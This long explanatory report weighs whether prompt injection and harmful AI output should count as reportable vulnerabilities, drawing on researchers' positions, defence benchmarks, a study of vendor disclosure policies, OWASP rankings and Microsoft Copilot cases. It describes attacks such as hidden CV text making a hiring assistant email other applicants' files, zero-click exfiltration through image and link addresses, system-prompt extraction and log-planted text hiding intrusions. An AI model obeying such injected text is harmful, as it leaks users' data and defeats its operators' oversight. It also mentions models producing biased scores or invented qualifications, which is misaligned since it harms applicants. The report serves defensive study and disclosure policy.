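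Text can redirect a model even without an outside attacker. Willison highlights a 2026 report in which OpenAI found that models in training had subverted themselves through the summaries they wrote to free up working space. He calls these self-generated prompt injections. They fall outside OpenAI's definition, which requires a third party, but a researcher who cares mainly about whether text can redirect a model would count them.

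A definition that counts obeying an attacker as a flaw applies to nearly every product in which a language model reads outside text, so it can't help a triage team decide which report to open first. The damage also depends on the model as well as its tools, because some models follow injected instructions far more often than others. Defenders of the broad definition can reply that vendors should measure and reduce this tendency before anyone is harmed.

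### Thacker and Miessler

Researchers who earn bug bounties have a practical reason to resist the broad view. In his November 2025 blog post *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Joseph Thacker says he used to report prompt injection as a flaw in its own right. He now estimates that it is a delivery mechanism about 95% of the time, and thinks the real bug in those cases is whatever the application lets the model do next.

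He illustrates this with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A malicious message can get the summary to an attacker by three routes, and each has a different fix:

- The application automatically loads an external image and leaks the summary in the process. The developer can restrict images to trusted sites or ask the user before loading them.
- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The developer can require the user to approve outgoing messages.
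- The assistant opens a web address that carries the summary. The developer can limit it to addresses the user has supplied.

A developer could instead add a line to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in emails. Thacker recommends doing so but warns that attackers can usually get around it.

He complains that some bounty managers see "prompt injection" in several reports and close all but one as duplicates, which has cost him and his friends money. He suggests naming reports after the bug, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". This would help with the grouping problem created by the vendors' rules, and it fits the vendors' test almost perfectly.

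Thacker makes an exception for the remaining 5% of cases, where he accepts that the injection is itself the vulnerability. Suppose a company uses AI to review its security logs, and an intruder plants text in the logs that makes the model overlook the intrusion. The only control outside the model that could prevent this is having a person check every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the tool.

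Daniel Miessler, a friend who had been debating the question with him, replied the next day in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). Miessler compares an AI application to the Pope, who has to walk among thousands of people to do his job. Being close to a crowd is a vulnerability even if nobody attacks and his staff accept the risk. Likewise, a company may have to let its assistant read untrusted text, but accepting the risk doesn't remove it.

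Miessler also argues from the precedent of SQL injection. Everyone calls it a vulnerability, and it is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. SQL injection and prompt injection both arise when a system confuses data with commands, so he thinks consistency requires the same label. However, the catalogue's entries describe general types of flaw, and a particular website has a vulnerability only if its developers have made that mistake in a place an attacker can reach. The precedent therefore supports calling prompt injection a weakness at least as much as it supports calling it a vulnerability.

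His more practical argument is that people stop looking for alternatives to a danger they regard as inherent. The Pope's staff may consider a body double if they see the crowd as a vulnerability. Engineers who see the confusion of data and instructions the same way may invent ways to sign instructions or separate them from data in hardware. Miessler reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him a solution would need a fundamental advance in computer science. But it is hard to know how much the label affects research. ASIDE was already exploring a new way to represent instructions in 2025, while the argument over the label continued.

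The two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Miessler agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounties exist to fix acute problems. He objects to applying the bounty's definition to everything else a security team does. A company could follow both men's advice by rejecting bounty reports of prompt injection that show no impact, while still recording prompt injection as a product risk.

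### The model as an untrusted user

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads to a third position. David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability but locates the mistake in the application around the model. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated them. On this reading, the model's confusability is a weakness that designers have to plan around. Designers create a vulnerability when they trust the model with more than they would trust the people whose text it reads.

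In practice, this means treating the model like an untrusted user. David C endorses a rule, taken from an online discussion between two developers, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could. Ordinary software should enforce the limit, because a rule in the prompt is just more text the model can misread. Designers should also assume that an attacker who controls the model can use every tool attached to it. He suggests that if designers can't tolerate the worst result, the task may not suit a language model.

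This rule is demanding because people want an email assistant that can read a stranger's message, look through their own files and draft an answer in one go. A vendor that applied the rule strictly would make its product safer but would probably have fewer customers.

### One hiring assistant

In the earlier CV example, hidden text makes a hiring assistant email all the other CVs to the candidate. Most of the vendors would accept a report of this, but the three positions differ on where the fault lies.

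| Position | Where the fault lies | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (Miessler) | The model can't reliably tell a CV from its instructions | Reduce the risk now and look for a design that separates the two |
| Delivery mechanism (Thacker) | The assistant can send email without approval | Make the recruiter approve each outgoing message |
| Weakness (David C) | A program that reads strangers' text has access to everyone's files | While the model reads a CV, give it that CV and nothing else |

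Thacker's fix is the easiest to build, but it works only if the recruiter reads each message before approving it. The dispute over Workspace Trust shows how readily people click through such requests. David C's rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The software would start afresh for each applicant, and ordinary code would sort the scores at the end, but the assistant could no longer compare two CVs side by side. Miessler's argument allows for both controls, but he would still record the vulnerability after the developer had added them.

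Without the email tool, the hidden text can only win the candidate an interview, but for Miessler that difference isn't important. Thacker would probably now agree with him, at least if nobody checks the assistant's choices, because he makes an exception for cases where the model makes the decision and the only reliable control is a person who reads every CV. David C's rule is stricter still. Candidates have no right to set their own scores, so a model under a candidate's influence shouldn't set them either, and perhaps the employer shouldn't use a model for this job.

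The researchers disagree most about the theft of files, which most of the vendors treat as a flaw. They come closest to agreeing about the rigged score, which Microsoft lists as a lesser impact. The rigged score involves no email tool that could be at fault, so the fault has to lie with the model or with the decision to rely on it.

### Whether anyone can fix it

The choice between these positions depends partly on whether prompt injection will ever have a fix. Two years before David C's post, the NCSC suggested that it might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C accepts part of that comparison. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted safer defaults, and the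 flaw is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, but he sees no equivalent defaults that would end it. Miessler uses the comparison to justify the word "vulnerability", but David C worries that it will make developers expect a patch.

Tests of defences largely support David C, though the results depend on the attacker. A fixed attack uses the same text every time, while an adaptive attacker learns whether an attempt worked and changes the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attackers with plenty of computing power. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Several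 members of the team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the criticism came from the vendors' own staff.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited attacker in *AutoDojo*. It was told only whether an injection had succeeded, and it had few attempts. The table shows how often injections succeeded in the two studies. Its last two rows come from tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

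| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Retrains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to actions the request calls for | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

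The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and attackers. Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and an attacker who could see the filter's confidence scores bypassed it 71% of the time. A defence's failure rate depends on the model and the attacker, so a vendor can't quote a customer a single figure.

Defences that restrict an agent's actions did best against adaptive attacks, which fits the advice to treat the model as untrusted. Some of them track where each piece of data came from, so rewording an attack shouldn't help if the rules are correct. This is the closest equivalent so far to a parameterised query. But Ma and colleagues found that such defences can also make agents worse at ordinary tasks. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, caused the largest drop in ordinary performance on four of the five models. With DRIFT, an agent running on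 Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. Two other defences, Progent and ROPE, lowered completion by at most seven percentage points, although Ma and three co-authors also helped to develop ROPE and so had an interest in its success.

A defence can enforce very little when the user asks an agent to take its instructions from outside text. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the agent is right to follow the list, so an attacker who can edit it only needs to add an ordinary-looking task. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Better separation of data from instructions would not fully solve this, because the user has asked the agent to treat the data as instructions.

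*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition organised by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of late 2025. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. But most scenarios also required them to hide the attack from the user, and they couldn't spread it over several turns. Even a 0.5% rate means one success in 200 attempts, which is too many for an assistant that reads a stranger's email every few minutes.

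Newer defences block more attacks but don't stop them all. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a system that trains agents on a wider variety of attacks and teaches them to check each action against the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on two small models. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were known weak spots. One retrained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so robustness doesn't always make an agent less useful.

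*RAISED* (2026) reports an attempt to test another recent defence against an adaptive attacker, and its developers were more cautious about their results. In most of the tests the attack tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers therefore did not count these results as evidence of robustness and said the defence's robustness remained an open question.

### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

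Security researchers normally report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025), Michael Bargury argued that this custom makes little sense for prompt injection. A vendor that blocks one prompt barely protects anyone, because researchers often find another that works the same day. Announcing a fix can even do harm, since customers may relax while the weakness remains.

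Bargury regards an agent's exposure to attack as a design choice: vendors trade safety for power, and customers have to live with the result. Customers can't judge that trade without seeing vivid examples of what can go wrong, so he would treat injections like malware. Researchers share each new virus quickly, or at least its hash (a short fingerprint that identifies the file), rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may not realise it has made.

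The malware comparison is imperfect because a hash helps defenders recognise a file without giving anyone a working copy, while a published injection is the attack itself. A hash of the injection would be safe to share but nearly useless, because changing one word of the injection would change the hash. Malware authors can evade hashes in much the same way, but defenders of ordinary computers have many other ways to catch malicious programs.

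Private reporting still makes sense when the report identifies a route of attack that the vendor can close. Researchers at Salt Labs found that a malicious email could get the AI agent Manus to run an attacker's code on its server. Meta patched that flaw through its bug bounty, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass AI agent protections with JavaScript obfuscation*. The patch did not prevent other injections, but it closed a route that outsiders could have copied from the published account. That danger has grown since Bargury wrote. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents through indirect prompt injection.

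The case for keeping attack reports private is weaker when there is nothing to patch. Vendors can retrain their models on individual attacks, but this may help less than they expect. In the research that Help Net Security describes, a model was trained on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and new attacks still succeeded on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks. When the same model was trained on 4,282 attacks from another tool, new attacks succeeded on at most 11. The researchers attributed this result partly to the number of attacks that repeated one trick in different words. A vendor that receives a thousand private reports of the same trick may learn little from most of them, and its customers don't see any of them.

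Researchers have tried several compromises when publishing attacks. Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about their attacks, then published all their prompts so that users would know the risks. They did not plant any on public pages, where strangers might have been affected. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that criminals could misuse their methods, but judged it more dangerous to let developers keep trusting defences that only appeared to work.

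Dziemian and colleagues published their success rates and test environment but limited who received the attacks. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models, and government AI institutes in the UK and the US received the full set. The public received 95 attacks on Qwen, an openly available model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which developed Beam, is also sponsoring a public bounty with other AI companies for indirect injections against agents already in commercial use.

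These arrangements give customers much of what Bargury wants them to have, because the published results let them compare how often different models fail. Customers can't yet learn from the results which of the products they have already bought are open to attack, which is the information vendors are most likely to ask researchers to withhold.

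## Whether harmful or false output should be reportable

AI assistants can harm people even when no one has attacked the system. A hiring assistant might give lower scores to applicants whose names suggest a particular ethnic background, or invent a degree for one candidate so that a better one misses out on an interview. A general chatbot might tell someone that two medicines are safe together when they aren't. The arguments about prompt injection don't apply to these cases, because no data has leaked and no outsider's text has redirected the model. On the harm-based view, outsiders should still be able to report such output as a flaw because it hurts people.

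Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, mention two academic proposals for reporting AI flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) would extend reporting beyond security to issues such as bias, validity and misuse. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain.

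All of this would help someone investigating the hiring assistant. One low score can't prove discrimination, but a researcher could submit 200 CVs twice, changing only the names, and report the average difference in score. A standard form could have fields for the CVs, the number of runs and the difference in score, so that the vendor could repeat the test. Inventing applicants may break the product's terms of use, so legal protection would matter. If a small firm built the assistant on another company's model, the researcher may not know which company should get the report.

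False output is harder to report this way. Every language model sometimes makes false statements, so a report of one invented degree adds little to what the vendor already knows. A report that the assistant invents qualifications for one in 25 candidates from a particular country would be much more useful, though it would take far more work. With dangerous advice, it matters how the researcher obtained it. If an ordinary question about medicines gets a dangerous answer, other people who ask it will probably get one too. If the researcher needed a jailbreak to get the answer, fewer users will see it, but some of them may be looking for ways to hurt someone else.

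### The vendors' objections

Vendors usually say that harmful or false output has no single fix and belongs in other channels. In its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, OpenAI calls these issues "strictly out of scope" and says that solving them takes significant research and "a broader approach". Amazon suggests in its policy that they may only be "about responsible AI usage", with no clear security impact for the company to verify.

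The first objection is true of the model but often not of the product. Nobody can patch a language model so that it never treats two names differently. But the firm that sells the hiring assistant could remove names from CVs before passing them to the model, which is a small change to ordinary software. The fix would be incomplete, since a school or postcode can also suggest ethnicity, but the researcher could rerun the same 200 CVs to see whether the gap had narrowed. Some content flaws can therefore be fixed much like the leaks Thacker described, by changing the application around the model.

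Piao and colleagues offer a better argument for the vendors. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive or false text. If people expect more of AI vendors, their expectations about preventing harm may have changed, rather than the nature of security. The comparison works well for a recruiter who asks an assistant to polish an insulting letter, but less well for a rejected applicant, because a spell-checker only corrects what somebody has written, whereas the hiring assistant produced the score itself.

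### What 264 vendors accept

In a paper presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Piao, Li and Woods studied what vendors' policies cover. They took 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI, then looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and in security.txt files, where websites can list their security contacts.

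Of the 264 companies, 168 had a reporting policy or contact. About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 21 companies gave little more than an address. The other 96 companies, or 36%, had no reporting channel. Only 8% of model providers lacked one, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms.

The researchers split the policies by their headings into 1,011 parts, such as scope, rewards and ineligible flaws, and searched them for AI terms from glossaries. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI. Their policies contained 422 relevant passages. Two researchers separately classified the same 100 passages by theme, and one of them classified the rest after the team discussed the disagreements.

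To check that the classification didn't depend on who did it, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which the two researchers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.816. If p_e were 0.5, for example, they would have agreed on about 91% of the passages.

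The 264 vendors fell into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Approach to AI reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Explain which reports they want, or offer a separate channel | Google, Amazon, OpenAI |
| Silent | 115 | Have a policy or contact that doesn't address AI | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | Have no channel (96) or refuse AI reports (7) | Otter, Tripadvisor, Nubank |

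Nine members of the proactive group, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and give detailed rules for them. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, don't take AI issues through the formal programme. They provide a separate form or address for these reports but don't pay for them.

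A vendor's profile does not reliably predict whether it will accept a particular report. Microsoft is classed as proactive but excludes harmful text from its Copilot bounty. Cursor has patched a flaw that let an injected prompt run code, even though it is classed as silent. Another 49 silent vendors use platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include OWASP's risk categories for language models. A researcher can select the right category and still not know whether the vendor accepts such reports.

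Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives some of these counts, with percentages calculated from them. The paper's text gives both 45% and 42% for harmful output, and both 17% and 14% for hallucination.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
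| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These numbers are so small that one more vendor accepting hallucinations would have raised the last figure to 25%. The figure for harmful output may also be too high, because the category includes insecure output, such as generated code that another program runs without checking it. That can be an ordinary security flaw, so some of the ten acceptances may have nothing to do with offensive or false text. Still, vendors nearly always accept flaws defined by the protection they break, and disagree about flaws defined by the content of the model's output.

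The lack of a direct fix was one of the rarest reasons vendors gave for excluding AI reports of any kind, and Piao and colleagues found it in only two policies. Eight vendors cited insufficient evidence of impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, five said that the results were hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low. A careful test of the hiring assistant would answer the complaint about reproducibility, but it wouldn't necessarily answer the one about impact. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Evidence of discrimination, however strong, wouldn't meet that standard, because discrimination isn't a security impact in the usual sense.

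Payment doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. The researchers also found that policy changes in 2024 included new bounty prices for issues such as bias and the misuse of generated content. The travel company Skyscanner gives outsiders a sample query to test for bias.

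### Forty-one percent of incidents, five percent of vendors

Piao, Li and Woods then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, and they linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors in their study. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, so content safety accounted for 41%. Only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such issues.

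The two percentages don't measure the same thing. The 5% is about 13 of all 264 vendors, most of which have no channel or don't mention AI. That is roughly a quarter of the 48 that mention AI. Most of the gap therefore comes from companies that have never stated a position, rather than from companies that considered content reports and refused them.

The 5% figure also weights all vendors equally, although a few companies account for a large share of the incidents. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company references and 26% of those concerning misinformation, while Google accounted for 23% of those concerning discrimination. If OpenAI alone had started accepting misinformation reports, the share of vendors accepting them would have risen by less than half a percentage point, but the change would have mattered more than the same decision by dozens of smaller firms.

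Some of the incidents also have little to do with chat assistants. The database goes back more than a decade, and only 45% of its incidents date from 2023 or 2024. The rest happened earlier, when generative assistants were either unavailable or very new. Elsewhere, the paper puts toxic content and false information at 47% of incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the 41% for the two broader categories that contain them.

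The database's heavy reliance on media reports and public submissions introduces a further bias. Piao and colleagues warn that it may overrepresent misinformation, which is meant to attract attention and is often of political interest. Security flaws may be missing because vendors fixed them quietly or nobody noticed the attacks.

By a rough calculation, if content incidents were twice as likely as other incidents to enter the database, their true share would be (41/2) / (41/2 + 59), or about 26%. If they were five times as likely, it would be about 12%. Content would still be a substantial part of the harm, but it would no longer look like the dominant part.

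The bias could also run the other way. A chatbot that insults a celebrity gets into the newspapers, but an applicant who loses an interview because of an unfair score will probably never know, and the discrimination stays hidden from the public unless somebody tests for it. The 41% could therefore be too high or too low.

The study is better evidence of how vendors responded to the first wave of chat assistants than of what they accept now. Its incidents end in December 2024, and its policies run to August 2025. Google introduced its separate AI bounty a few months later, and in March 2026 OpenAI began to pay for some safety reports, which would probably move it out of the unpaid back-channel group.

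The researchers also compared the policies with academic papers on AI security from four security conferences. They report 260 papers in the abstract but 359 in the description of their method. More than half dealt with attacks on the model itself, such as copying it or corrupting its training data. Academics publishing at these conferences have thus paid about as little attention to harmful content as the vendors have, but researchers who study discrimination or psychological harm often publish elsewhere.

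Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track harmful output through dedicated reporting systems and usage monitoring, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They don't conclude that vendors should put harmful output in scope, despite their paper's title, which comes from Google's rules. Their recommendation requires less of vendors than the harm-based view does, and is easier to defend on the evidence, because a count of incidents can show that a problem exists without showing that a bounty would reduce it.

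### Where content reports go now

The large vendors accept content reports, but their channels suit some reporters much better than others. Microsoft takes them through its security portal as "AI derived harm", though they typically earn no bounty. Microsoft says a researcher whose report falls outside the bounty may still get public acknowledgement if the report leads to a vulnerability fix. Content reports don't easily meet that condition, because Microsoft doesn't treat harmful content as a vulnerability.

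In its Copilot rules, Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. This may work when a flaw's location is clear, but someone who finds that Copilot gives biased answers can't easily tell from outside whether the cause is OpenAI's model or Microsoft's instructions to it. Each company could reasonably send the researcher to the other. The kind of relay that Longpre and colleagues propose would address this problem. Piao and colleagues similarly suggest that companies that build on someone else's model should either forward reports or say whose model they use and where to report its flaws.

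Google's preferred channel, the feedback button in each product, is a sensible way to hear from users, but output can also harm people who aren't users. The applicant with the unfair score can't use the button because they have no account on the hiring assistant, and the recruiter who does have an account may see nothing wrong.

Anthropic has experimented with paying for reports of one kind of content problem, the universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that defeats a model's restrictions across many topics. By the USENIX study's cut-off in August 2025, it had expanded its bounty to its models' safeguards, with a focus on these jailbreaks. This focus avoids much of the difficulty with endless variants, because rewording one forbidden request doesn't make a technique universal, and blocking a universal technique protects against many requests. Anthropic's newer infrastructure bounty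 excludes jailbreaks.

OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for harmful output, and its Safety Bug Bounty can pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. If the biased hiring assistant were an OpenAI product, a researcher could argue that removing names from CVs is such a remedy, but it is less clear that the applicant would count as a user.

These arrangements favour people who deliberately defeat a safeguard. A skilled tester who breaks a restriction on weapons information may be paid by Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who shows that an ordinary request gets a discriminatory or false answer can usually report it only through an unpaid channel, even though that answer may reach far more people.

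### Why prompt injection can rank both first and twelfth

OWASP provides a second comparison between what security specialists worry about and what goes wrong. Its August 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications that use language models put prompt injection first, as the two previous editions had. But OWASP (2026) also checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for the first time, and prompt injection ranked twelfth in the incident data.

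RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) reports that the expert ranking came from a survey of roughly 29 practitioners and the incident ranking from 7,714 records. The records came from three vulnerability databases (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) and AIAAIC, a database of harm involving AI. OWASP's classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign a category. In the final list, OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The project's leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to override the practitioners' judgement.

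The two rankings had a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance. There were too few voters and too few categories (about a dozen) to tell which.

"Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," OWASP argues in a report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This may partly explain the low count, but it is hard to test, because a low count could also mean that attackers haven't tried very hard or that nobody recognised the attacks. Adaptive attackers still defeat many published defences in the laboratory. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, good defences can't be the whole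 explanation.

RockCyber's explanation, that vulnerability databases aren't designed to record prompt injection, is more convincing. A CVE describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. An injection exploits a model that is working as its makers intended, and often there is no version to name and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. An attack may also leave little evidence, because a model that follows a planted instruction can produce a fluent answer without any error message.

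Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* that the way people label incidents also affects the count. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that referred to language models or related software. GitHub's records had no field for showing whether a flaw involved a language model, and advisories normally describe the mistake in the code instead. For example, one flaw in the spacy-llm package is listed as code injection, although an attacker would exploit it through prompt templates and model-generated text.

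Two of the researchers then read 100 of the advisories and assigned each to one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list. They found prompt injection in 18%, behind supply chain risks at 44% and excessive agency at 20%. (Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.) More than a third of the advisories belonged in several categories. If a malicious document makes an agent run a command, different analysts could reasonably record prompt injection, excessive agency or code injection.

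Prompt injection was thus the third most common risk in this sample, even though GitHub's advisories were also one of OWASP's sources. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Shifat and colleagues looked only at open-source software and used an older list of categories. But they suggest that OWASP could have ranked prompt injection much higher than twelfth if it had sorted its records differently.

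Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in OWASP's final ranking. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP argues that wrong answers have become more dangerous now that they can feed straight into decisions and tool calls. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a critical vulnerability and files a report about it, so that an engineer spends three hours looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

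This is some of the best evidence for the harm-based view, because it comes from a security organisation whose members mostly hadn't expected it. It also covers a more recent period than the USENIX study. But the two findings aren't entirely independent. People who maintain vulnerability databases have little reason to record an ordinary false answer, so most of OWASP's misinformation cases presumably come from AIAAIC, which collects harms much as the AI Incident Database does. Misinformation's high rank may therefore depend on how many of the 7,714 records came from AIAAIC. A larger sample of CVEs would have lowered that rank without any change in how often people were misled.

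### What data would settle the question

Researchers couldn't find out whether reporting policies track harm by collecting more incidents of the same kind, because a larger database can still record one type of harm more readily than another. They would need a measure that doesn't depend on journalists or on people who file bug reports.

Vendors could let independent reviewers examine random samples of conversations, with identifying details removed. Reviewers could then estimate how often each product gives false, dangerous or discriminatory answers per million requests. Incident databases can't provide this rate because they don't record how many requests went well. To detect harms that aren't visible in a single conversation, such as unfair scoring, reviewers would need controlled tests like the one with the 200 CVs. They would also have to follow up some cases to see what happened next,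 since a false answer that the user ignores does much less damage than one that leads to somebody losing a job.

Vendors would also need to publish what outsiders report to them, including the reports they reject. Google's plan to publish its highest-paid reports won't help much, because content reports don't qualify. A table of reports received, accepted and acted on, broken down by type of harm, would show whether the separate channels lead to changes.

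With both sets of data, researchers could test whether accepting content reports does any good. They could compare vendors before and after a policy change, using the dates of the 205 changes recorded in the USENIX study, but vendors often release new models around the same time, and any improvement may come from those models. A fairer test would compare pairs of similar faults within a single product, where an outsider had reported only one fault in each pair. If the reported faults became rarer much sooner than the others, the case for making harmful output reportable would be strong. If both declined at the same rate, vendors could fairly claim that their own testing was already finding these problems.

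## Who has to be harmed: the Microsoft Copilot reports

Microsoft has rejected some reports about manipulating its Copilot assistants and accepted others, so the two groups can be compared under one company's rules. Copilot is the name of several products, chiefly a consumer assistant (Copilot Personal) and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with an employee's company email and files. On January 6, 2026, BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft had rejected a set of reports from cybersecurity engineer John Russell. A week later, Microsoft fixed Reprompt, a flaw in Copilot Personal that also relied on prompt injection, and it fixed three more flaws of this kind before the end of the year. The technique was much the same in the rejected and accepted reports, so something else must have determined Microsoft's decisions.

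### Russell's four reports

Russell said that he had found four security issues. TecnetOne, a technology company that retold the dispute on its blog, lists them under three headings, perhaps because it counts direct and indirect injection together:

- Direct and indirect prompt injection made Copilot reveal its system prompt.
- Copilot blocks uploads of certain file types, but Russell could disguise a blocked file as ordinary text and have Copilot rebuild it during the session.
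- Copilot ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where it executes code.

Microsoft closed all of the cases. In a statement summarised by Mynavi News, it said a report may be out of scope if the behaviour doesn't breach a security boundary, affects only the reporter's own environment, or reveals only low-privilege information that Microsoft doesn't consider sensitive enough. The last reason fits the system prompt, and the other two fit the file and the commands.

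The file report drew the most attention. According to TecnetOne, Copilot restricts file types for security reasons, so Russell had got past a protection that Microsoft had installed. The bypass removes a layer of defence if the filter shields the servers that process uploads, but it matters very little if the filter mostly keeps out formats that Copilot handles badly. In both cases, the person who uploads the file has only got Copilot to read something they already had.

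Other researchers were divided. One supported Russell by describing a Word document whose invisible text made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Others thought his findings followed from language models' known difficulty in separating instructions from data. Mynavi also reports the view that these were real vulnerabilities caused by poor input checking, but that complaining about them one at a time was the wrong way to get them fixed.

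Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. If so, Microsoft could probably have blocked them too. That is a good argument against calling the behaviour inevitable, but a weaker one against Microsoft's stated reasons, which concerned the behaviour's effect, because a flaw can be easy to fix and still harm nobody.

### The attacks Microsoft accepted

The earliest of the accepted attacks is EchoLeak, which the research team Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sent an employee an innocuous-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot later retrieved that email together with confidential material. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* explains that Copilot then put the material into a web address pointing to the attacker's server. Cato Networks (2025), which later bought the team's parent company, says that no setting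 or user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

The researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but the victim did have to use Copilot. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* describes a sequence in which the employee makes an ordinary business request, such as asking Copilot to summarise an earnings report.

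On December 3, the same team, by then called Cato AI Labs, published its three Copilot leaks of autumn 2026 under the name ReLeak. Each leak sent data out by a different route: an image address fetched by Bing, Microsoft's search engine; a generated document whose links Microsoft's background services opened; or the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each route worked independently and received its own CVE.

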